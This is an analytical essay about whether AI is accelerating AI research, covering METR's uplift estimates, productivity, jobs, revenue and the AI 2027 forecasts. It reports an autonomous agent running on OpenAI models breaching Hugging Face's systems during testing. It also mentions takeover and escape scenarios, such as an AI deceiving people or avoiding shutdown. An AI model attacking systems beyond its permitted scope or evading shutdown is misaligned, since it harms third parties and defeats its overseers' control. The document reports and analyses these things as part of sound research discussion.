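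In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed overstates the benefit because people use AI partly for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. If the same ratio applied to the Slack polls at Anthropic, twelve times the speed would mean about six to eight times the value. METR is sceptical of the survey answers, partly because its own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents did.

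In Anthropic's more formal staff survey of March 2026, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, examines this figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The post argues that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

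In May, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier survey in its February risk report. It found that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the model in question was very low, but only because of other evidence.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also measures how much code it produces. Claude now writes most of that code, but Claude's share is a poor measure of acceleration, because it can't go above 100% and people may be letting AI type what they would have typed. The amount of code is more informative. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, each contributor added about 2.5 times as many lines a day to Anthropic's shared code as in 2021–2024. The figure rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the second quarter of 2026.

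In a note from July, Thomas Kwa of METR works out what the eightfold rise implies for research. Suppose that before AI, researchers spent half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking, planning and writing. If neither kind of work easily replaces the other, but neither is useless without the other, eight times the code with no change in the rest gives

*researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8*

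The result barely changes if coding is easier or harder to replace with other work. Kwa again uses an elasticity of substitution, here between code and a researcher's other work, and asks what has to be true for output to rise eightfold:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
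| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend the time they save on that other work, so they will produce eight times the code only if AI makes coding enormously faster. If code can replace most other work, they will code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up per hour is enough to produce eight times the code. By mathematical coincidence, the two effects almost cancel out when code output rises about eightfold.

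The eightfold rise may overstate the uplift because the average line of code may be less useful than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. Dividing by a central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which reduces the uplift to about two. Researchers may also be writing code that adds almost nothing. People at METR have had AI diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method just to check one result. Some may write more code than is useful because they enjoy it. After considering these doubts, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

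In the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, a similar rise in lines of code brought a much smaller rise in releases. A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic's extra code has achieved very little. The study does give a reason not to measure output by lines of code, but it doesn't show how much they overstate output in research. A release has to satisfy users, whereas a researcher can write code for one experiment, read the result and throw the code away.

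Kwa's estimate can also be used to check Cotra's. Cotra's first two steps, worked in reverse, imply that a researcher uplift of 2.5 makes algorithms progress about 1.6 times as fast and raises the overall pace to 1.3 to 1.4 times the old pace. That is at the bottom of METR's range and matches METR's figure with all developers included. Both estimates can be right, since Kwa's covers only coding from April to June, while Cotra's covers everything researchers do and is for October. But the October uplift would then have to be about four times Kwa's figure, whether because the models improved that quickly or because they help a great deal outside coding.

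Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during 2026. In April it wrote that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Anthropic's chart of automation levels measures the share of research work that Claude leads, which the company put at 26% in September. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, the whole would take 74% as long, making research about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up much of the work that people still lead. This agrees with what Anthropic's researchers told METR about their experiments. The chart is the company's own estimate, and deciding who leads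 shared work takes a lot of judgement.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR tests the models as well as the company. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

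In March 2025 METR had estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, so the pace has roughly doubled here too. Part of the speedup came before AI could do much research, since Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration to October 2024.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and those tasks are easier to specify than most work, so the figure does not mean that a company can leave the model alone for three working days. Narayanan's team found in its work on reliability that a model's average success rate is of little help in judging whether to trust a particular result. This is sometimes less of a problem for an AI laboratory than for other employers. If a program can check the answer, the laboratory can run ten attempts and keep one that works, but it can't do that when deciding which research direction to take.

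Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the measurements are getting harder to make. To time people on tasks that last several days, METR has to find experts and pay them for those days. Once models beat those experts, human time is also a less useful guide to how difficult a task is for AI. The time horizon measures what a model can do when given a task. It leaves out how long the laboratory then waits for chips or for a colleague's decision.

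### Why outsiders saw so little

Naam's claim that there was no visible acceleration came before METR's assessment, and it was a reasonable reading of the public record. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looks only at public models can see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate before or after it. The result changes when METR adds the unreleased models. Using the newer ones raised the estimated acceleration on the index from about 1.7 to 1.9.

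Naam's dismissal is therefore out of date on whether anything has sped up, at least at Anthropic. His argument about diminishing returns is unaffected, because it concerns whether the loop can sustain itself. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, had also forecast a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

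Sceptics can still fairly question what the index measures. It covers tasks with gradable answers, where everyone agrees that AI is improving fastest, and METR calls the link to wider abilities uncertain. Some of the rise may also come from training that fits the benchmarks too closely. Narayanan's distinction between automating tasks and making faster progress matters less here than it did for ordinary software, because METR measured the models the research produced as well as the work that went into it. The distinction still applies fully to the Slack polls and the figures on lines of code.

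The acceleration may also be real but temporary. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already raised this possibility about Mythos Preview, with which Anthropic seemed to gain at least half a year's normal progress in two months. METR thinks the unreleased models that followed make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. But even a year at double speed is compatible with returns to research below 1, since a large one-time increase in research effort can produce a burst that fades. To distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one, METR would need to see whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising as Claude improves, or whether the company needs an ever larger uplift just to maintain double speed.

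## How quickly new capability changes the world outside the labs

Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast without changing how anyone outside the company works. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy. That forecast is about how people work, so METR's findings cannot refute it. Economic statistics and company accounts are more relevant, as are a few events of 2026 in which AI affected people who had never chosen to use it.

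### Productivity and jobs

Output per hour of work in the United States is growing slightly faster than its long-run average, but it should be growing much faster if AI were already transforming the economy. In businesses outside farming, it rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous twelve years, but this faster period began almost three years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

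Growth looked much better in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020, but single quarters are unreliable. The bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported in November. The bureau also revised its figure for the whole year from 2.1%, in its earlier *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%, a change larger than the gap between the latest year and the long-run average.

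Even if AI is very useful, its effect could be hard to detect in these figures. Suppose it halves the time needed for tasks that make up 5% of all working hours. The same output then takes 97.5% of the hours, so output per hour rises by about 2.6%. If that gain is spread over five years, it adds only about half a percentage point a year. The statistics therefore rule out a transformed economy by late 2026, but they don't rule out the early years of a large change.

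Software engineering is a harder test for the normal-technology view, because AI writes most of the code at many firms and few regulations slow its use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor examine layoffs that executives or the press blamed on AI, and find other causes each time. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an activist investor had demanded cuts. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% because of AI they were already using. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state.

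Companies fill in that form themselves, so it is weak evidence. Layoffs are also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, because an employer that needs fewer people can hire fewer instead. They cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that software engineering jobs are still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have without AI. Three years of that would leave about 9% fewer jobs than otherwise, a substantial effect for such a new tool. The estimate leaves out self-employment, so some of the engineers who would have held those jobs may have started businesses.

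Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people still have to decide what to build and answer for the result. In the GitHub study behind this argument, agents that work alongside a programmer in real time increased lines of code by 741%, the number of proposed changes to projects by 65%, and releases by only 20%, so most of the gain did not reach users (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor also expect cheaper software to increase demand for it. If AI removed the third of the work that Narayanan attributes to execution, each product would need two-thirds of the labour, and demand would have to rise by half to keep the same number of engineers employed. They think this is realistic because the amount of software in the world has already grown about a millionfold.

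Young workers have more reason to worry. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and finds no economy-wide loss of jobs. But since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown about 10% in less exposed ones. This left employment in the most exposed group 19% lower relative to the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly cut hiring rather than dismissing people, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks rather than help people do them.

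Critics quickly offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when technology firms are excluded. But in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they also warn that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

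SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so any decline before then probably had other causes.

AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first job, and if so, the change took less than four years. That is much faster than "decades" suggests, but the change is limited to hiring in some occupations, and most of the workforce has seen little difference.

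### Record revenue and a billion users

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than productivity. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculated that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so growth was speeding up at a size where companies normally slow down. By then, the two companies' revenue was roughly a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in a little over six years. You and Bye use this extrapolation to argue that either growth slows within about six years or AI reshapes the whole economy, though they don't regard it as a reasonable forecast.

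OpenAI showed signs of a slowdown by December. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company's revenue rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below its own expectations. Anthropic added about $10 billion to its rate in October alone. Customers who switch between the two companies affect both figures, so OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn is weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole.

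These rates are also less reliable than ordinary revenue figures. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the latest 28 days by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month raises the result. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) compares the run rate with the company's actual revenue for the September quarter, which was just under $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. That quarter's revenue was still about twelve times that of the same quarter in 2025. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in the rate will slow, possibly sharply.

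The two companies' revenue figures also can't simply be added together, because they count some cloud sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for an Anthropic model through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and treats the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI gave investors a figure of $70 billion to try to match Anthropic's method, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

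| Company | Date in 2026 | Annual rate | Sales through cloud partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31 October | $81 billion | Counted in full |
| OpenAI | End of November | About $50 billion | Only its share of some sales |
| OpenAI, by Anthropic's method | September | About $70 billion | Counted in full |

On a common method, the total in late 2026 was therefore around $150 billion.

People have also taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI had more than a billion active users in July, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Facebook took at least six years to reach a billion. By December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, and roughly one in twelve paid for it, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

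The user numbers are good evidence of fast adoption but weak evidence of adaptation, the last and slowest of Narayanan's stages. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as much as an engineer who runs agents all day. Revenue is a better guide because people pay for what they find useful. But revenue may have risen so fast in 2026 mainly because coding agents became good enough to buy. You and Bye consider this explanation alongside causes that would last longer. They distinguish revenue growth due to better models from growth due to more people using existing models. Growth from new users slows once most of the likely customers have signed up, while growth from better models can continue as long as the models improve.

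### Effects that nobody has to adopt

AI can change mathematics quickly because mathematicians do not have to wait for customers to adopt a product. When AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, the work was finished as soon as a computer had checked the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, had an even wider immediate effect within mathematics. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, and those theorems now hold unconditionally. Almost nothing changed outside mathematics. The results are strong evidence of AI's capability and show how fast it can change a field whose product is knowledge, but they are poor evidence of how fast it can change hospitals or factories.

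Banks and messaging services protect people's money and secrets with cryptography, which uses calculations that are easy to do and impractical to reverse. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, had already noted two other statements that week, one from US security agencies and one from eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The government and the companies urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect the new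 US standards for these methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI also brought their switch forward to the first half of 2027. So even the companies that found the problem need months to protect themselves. Banks, hospitals and phone makers have to make the same change, and the change will not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later. Someone who had the method could use it without waiting for these organizations to switch. The usual delays in diffusion therefore slow the repair much more than the attack, as Chan and colleagues fear will happen with vaccines and viruses.

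The episode fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it. The risk arose during testing, and governments had to respond before the public could use the models. But the episode was more consistent with their confidence in human control. People decided what to publish, warned the authorities, and had a safer standard ready. It helped that the companies that found the weaknesses wanted to report them.

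The Hugging Face incident also began in a company's tests, but this one caused some damage. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent ran on its models. The Record wrote in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that the incident was likely to raise questions about liability and when companies must disclose such events.

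The incident had limited practical consequences. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI tightened the security of its testing environment, which it said would slow its own research. On 23 July two members of Congress, one from each party, cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

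Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before anyone told it where the attack came from, which supporters of resilience can cite as evidence. But slow adoption gave it no protection, because it had not adopted the models that attacked it. Congress reacted unusually fast, but the attack was over before the bill existed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that models with these skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. That is plausible, but security teams have to adopt the models first, and small organisations often have no security team.

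### When the company is its own first customer

Most of the delays Narayanan describes arise because the people who make a technology are not the people who use it. A hospital has to hear about a new model, buy it, train its staff and satisfy a regulator. Anthropic's researchers can start using a new Claude model as soon as it is ready. They already know the previous one, and they need nobody's approval to try the new one on a training program. If the model finds a better training method, the company can use that method immediately. Supporters of the fast-feedback view conclude that slow diffusion will hold back hospitals and factories but hardly affect AI research.

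The evidence so far partly supports them. Factory owners needed about forty years to reorganise around electric motors, while METR estimates that Anthropic doubled its pace of progress within about a year. That doubling came with a roughly eightfold rise in code, whereas the GitHub study found 30% more releases. The comparison is loose because Anthropic also uses AI for work other than coding, but it suggests that AI companies turn extra code into results more effectively than others do, though their results still grow much less than their code.

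Sceptics reply that an AI company still has to find chips, run experiments, collect data and make decisions. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who then ran a company that aims to automate all work, made an argument of this kind in a 2025 interview with Patel. Over the previous decade, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude. A major new ability, such as fluent language or advanced reasoning, had appeared with roughly every three. Besiroglu thought three or four more orders of magnitude might be possible before computing took up a sizeable share of the world's output. On that pattern, the remaining growth would produce roughly one more major ability, and they thought AI would need several.

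The limit on chips is real, but later progress has made the forecast less convincing. One of the missing abilities it listed was staying coherent over long tasks, and METR's time horizon has since risen from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. Counting major abilities is also somewhat arbitrary, and better algorithms can make up for some of the missing computing power.

A lack of data may limit what a self-improvement loop produces more than how fast it runs. Erdil observed that many human skills have no good training data. An AI company has detailed records of its own research, but few of how a nurse runs a ward or a manager settles a quarrel between departments. It has to get such records from customers or pay people to produce them. Rapid self-improvement might therefore first produce a system that is outstanding at AI research and uneven at other work. That unevenness would protect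 many jobs for a time, but it would not stop the system from improving its own code.

Decisions inside the company also take time, because staff have to review code, choose which results to trust and decide how much freedom to give their agents. OpenAI, for example, slowed its own research by tightening test security because it had adopted a capability faster than it could contain it. On the fast-feedback view, such delays are choices that competition will discourage. Narayanan considers them part of any responsible use of AI and thinks laws and norms can preserve them.

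You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more computing power, and computing power makes better AI. This loop depends on customers, so the limits on diffusion do apply to it. If businesses adopted AI slowly, AI companies would struggle to pay for their next data centres. Mills notes that Anthropic has signed computing deals that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Forlini reports that OpenAI is having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round.

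But a shortage of customers would take a long time to stop the research. According to a source who spoke to Forlini, OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate, the money would last nearly three years. A software-driven explosion would use chips the company already has, and could run its course before the money ran out. Slow diffusion is therefore a serious obstacle to a long expansion in computing power, but a weak one to a sudden burst of better algorithms.

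### What would still take years

Besiroglu thinks the term "intelligence explosion" is as misleading as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the growth of cities. Besiroglu and Erdil still expect explosive economic growth eventually, but from many such changes together rather than from intelligence alone.

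Medicine is the clearest example of a field where faster thinking is not enough. If a cancer trial measures how many patients are alive after five years, it takes at least five years. AI could help by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials works today, and AI raises this to five in ten. The same number of trials would then produce five times as many new medicines, but each would take as long to reach patients as before.

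Institutions can move faster when they have to. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. The ten to fifteen years that Narayanan cites for a cancer treatment are therefore not fixed. But nearly all of those eleven months went on testing and manufacturing, which a more intelligent designer could not have skipped.

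Factories have similar limits. An AI system might design a chip factory in an afternoon, but builders still have to pour the concrete, specialised suppliers have to make the machines, and a power company has to connect the site. Robots could eventually do much of this, but existing factories would have to build the robots first.

Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits protect people a great deal, so people need to worry less about how fast capabilities develop. They would strengthen the limits through liability law, industry-specific regulation, and professional norms that keep people accountable. They consider this a more resilient way to control AI's effects than slowing its development.

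Supporters of the fast-feedback view mostly accept that trials and factories will stay slow, but they find this much less reassuring, because an attack on a computer network doesn't depend on either. Physical limits offer some protection from an AI system that acts against people, because it would still need people to run power stations and replace broken chips. But it might be able to get them to do that work by paying or deceiving them, and the protection would weaken as companies gave more of these jobs to robots.

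## Predictions on record and what would change each side's mind

Both camps published their expectations in April 2025, so by December 2026 they could be compared with twenty months of events. *AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives many dates and numbers, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly described how change works and set few deadlines.

### The scenario and its dates

*AI 2027* is a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with a small team. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, and Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by RAND, a research institute. In one ending, the company races on and loses control of its AI, which eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can oversee them.

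| Date in the scenario | What happens | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear, impressive but unreliable | About right |
| Early 2026 | AI does much of the leading company's coding | About right |
| Mid-2026 | China pools its AI companies' work and computing power | No sign of it by August |
| Late 2026 | The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Partly right; hiring of the young has fallen, but the cause is disputed |
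| March 2027 | AI outdoes the best human programmers | Not yet due |
| September 2027 | AI outdoes the best human AI researchers | Not yet due |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence | Not yet due |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* continues the outline to a mostly automated economy by about 2029.

The team did not expect events to follow the story exactly. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. A missed detail is therefore weak evidence against their view, which depends much more on whether AI is improving at roughly the speed they described.

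In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of actual progress with the pace they had predicted. If a measure took twenty months to reach a level predicted for ten, its pace was 50%. Averaged over several kinds of measure, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on a well-known programming benchmark rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, well behind the predicted 85%.

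The overall figure depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and giving every prediction equal weight raises the median pace to 84%. The team had also published an incorrect graph of time horizons. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model implied.

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in its scenario. The scenario has coding fully automated around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months, until mid-2027, and superintelligence would follow near the end of 2028. This calculation assumes that every stage slows by the same proportion. If AI research hits a bottleneck that the scenario leaves out, the pace so far would be a poor guide to the pace afterwards.

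The measure closest to the dispute, how much AI speeds up software research, was behind the scenario in both gradings. In the scenario, AI makes the company's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If METR's assessment of Anthropic and Cotra's calculation from it are roughly right, at least one real company had reached that speedup by October.

The scenario did worse on politics and on relations between companies. In it, OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months, but the real lead at the end of 2025 was at most two months. OpenBrain's security is also good enough to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. In August the team doubted that Anthropic's or OpenAI's security was that good, since neither company was secure against its own AI agents.

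### Forecasts that moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, pushed their dates back during 2025. By November, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do virtually everything people can do was 2030, and Lifland's was 2035. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than their old one, largely because they now expected less acceleration before that point.

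In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland again moved their forecasts earlier. They forecast when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were faster growth in time horizons and the quality of one new Claude model.

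Their August update added a simpler method. It starts with u, the uplift that AI gives a company's programmers. Kokotajlo assumes that u − 1, the part due to AI, doubles at regular intervals, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Then

*months remaining = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1))*

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or roughly May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, gives late 2027. Kokotajlo thinks the uplift could conceivably have been as low as 1.04, which gives 2030 with a five-month doubling time. The fuller model lets the doubling time shrink, which makes the dates earlier.

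A reader of the update objected that even a twentyfold speed-up doesn't by itself show that a company could do without people, because a programmer is still doing the work. The reply was that AI takes over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair proxy for how much of the work is left. That is reasonable if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones, but Narayanan's argument about interstitial tasks is that the last ones are different.

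Kokotajlo was struck that this method, one based on revenue and the older one based on time horizons all gave similar dates. The three methods are less independent than this agreement suggests, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them and admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. These forecasters also disagree with each other. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, although the two share a model and most of their evidence. One of the team replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst".

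### Scoring the normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor gave too few dates for anyone to calculate a pace, but their predictions can still be marked right, wrong or undecided. The two most specific ones in the 2025 essay are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Others come from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

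| Prediction | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on the economy are gradual | None; "decades" | Right so far |
| AI may beat experts on most 2025 benchmarks, without the matching jobs becoming easy to automate | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI will probably not discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Already wrong if mathematics counts |
| AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion | None | Undecided |
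| People will outperform the best AI in many jobs | At least the next 50 years | Undecided |

The *AI 2027* team made the same prediction about science as Narayanan and Kapoor, so both expected too little. The economic prediction has held up, but it doesn't distinguish the two camps either, since both expected daily life to look much the same in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the main subjects of their theory, but they took less risk, because a forecast of gradual change over decades can hardly fail within two years.

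### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider group of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

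Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one such problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most. The best models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

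Forecasters did better on some other measures. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies was probably too high. Most people, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment.

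Todd traces his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. Scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a test can seem far beyond models' abilities a year or two before they master it.

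If one unexpected acceleration made every benchmark forecast too low, the ten misses are not ten separate pieces of evidence that forecasters are always too cautious. Results for 2025 alone were more mixed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents' forecasts were close on FrontierMath, too low on Cybench (a test of hacking skill), and too high on the programming benchmark that *AI 2027* got wrong.

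The choice of questions also favours the side that expects fast progress. Forecasting panels need questions with clear answers, so they ask about benchmarks and revenue, where AI has moved fastest. Few ask whether an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised, or whether a hospital has reorganised around AI. Todd's evidence should make people less sceptical of predictions of fast capability growth, but it barely counts against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had said benchmarks might soon be exhausted and would prove little about jobs.

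The record is also of little help in predicting what governments will do. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario predicted technology much better than society. Nardo thinks AI's future increasingly depends on politics, geopolitics and the economy, where the methods that worked for forecasting capabilities either can't be applied or give the wrong answer.

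### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists in the subject, put the chance at 20%. The 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute asked them to work together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

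Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. The groups' forecasts for a longer period were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to AI causing severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, including but not limited to extinction, and the concerned group gave 40%.

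This study was about catastrophe, not the speed of research, and its participants had seen only the AI of early 2023. But the *AI 2027* and normal-technology authors had the same difficulty two years later. At a workshop in July 2025, some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then wrote the first draft of their joint statement.

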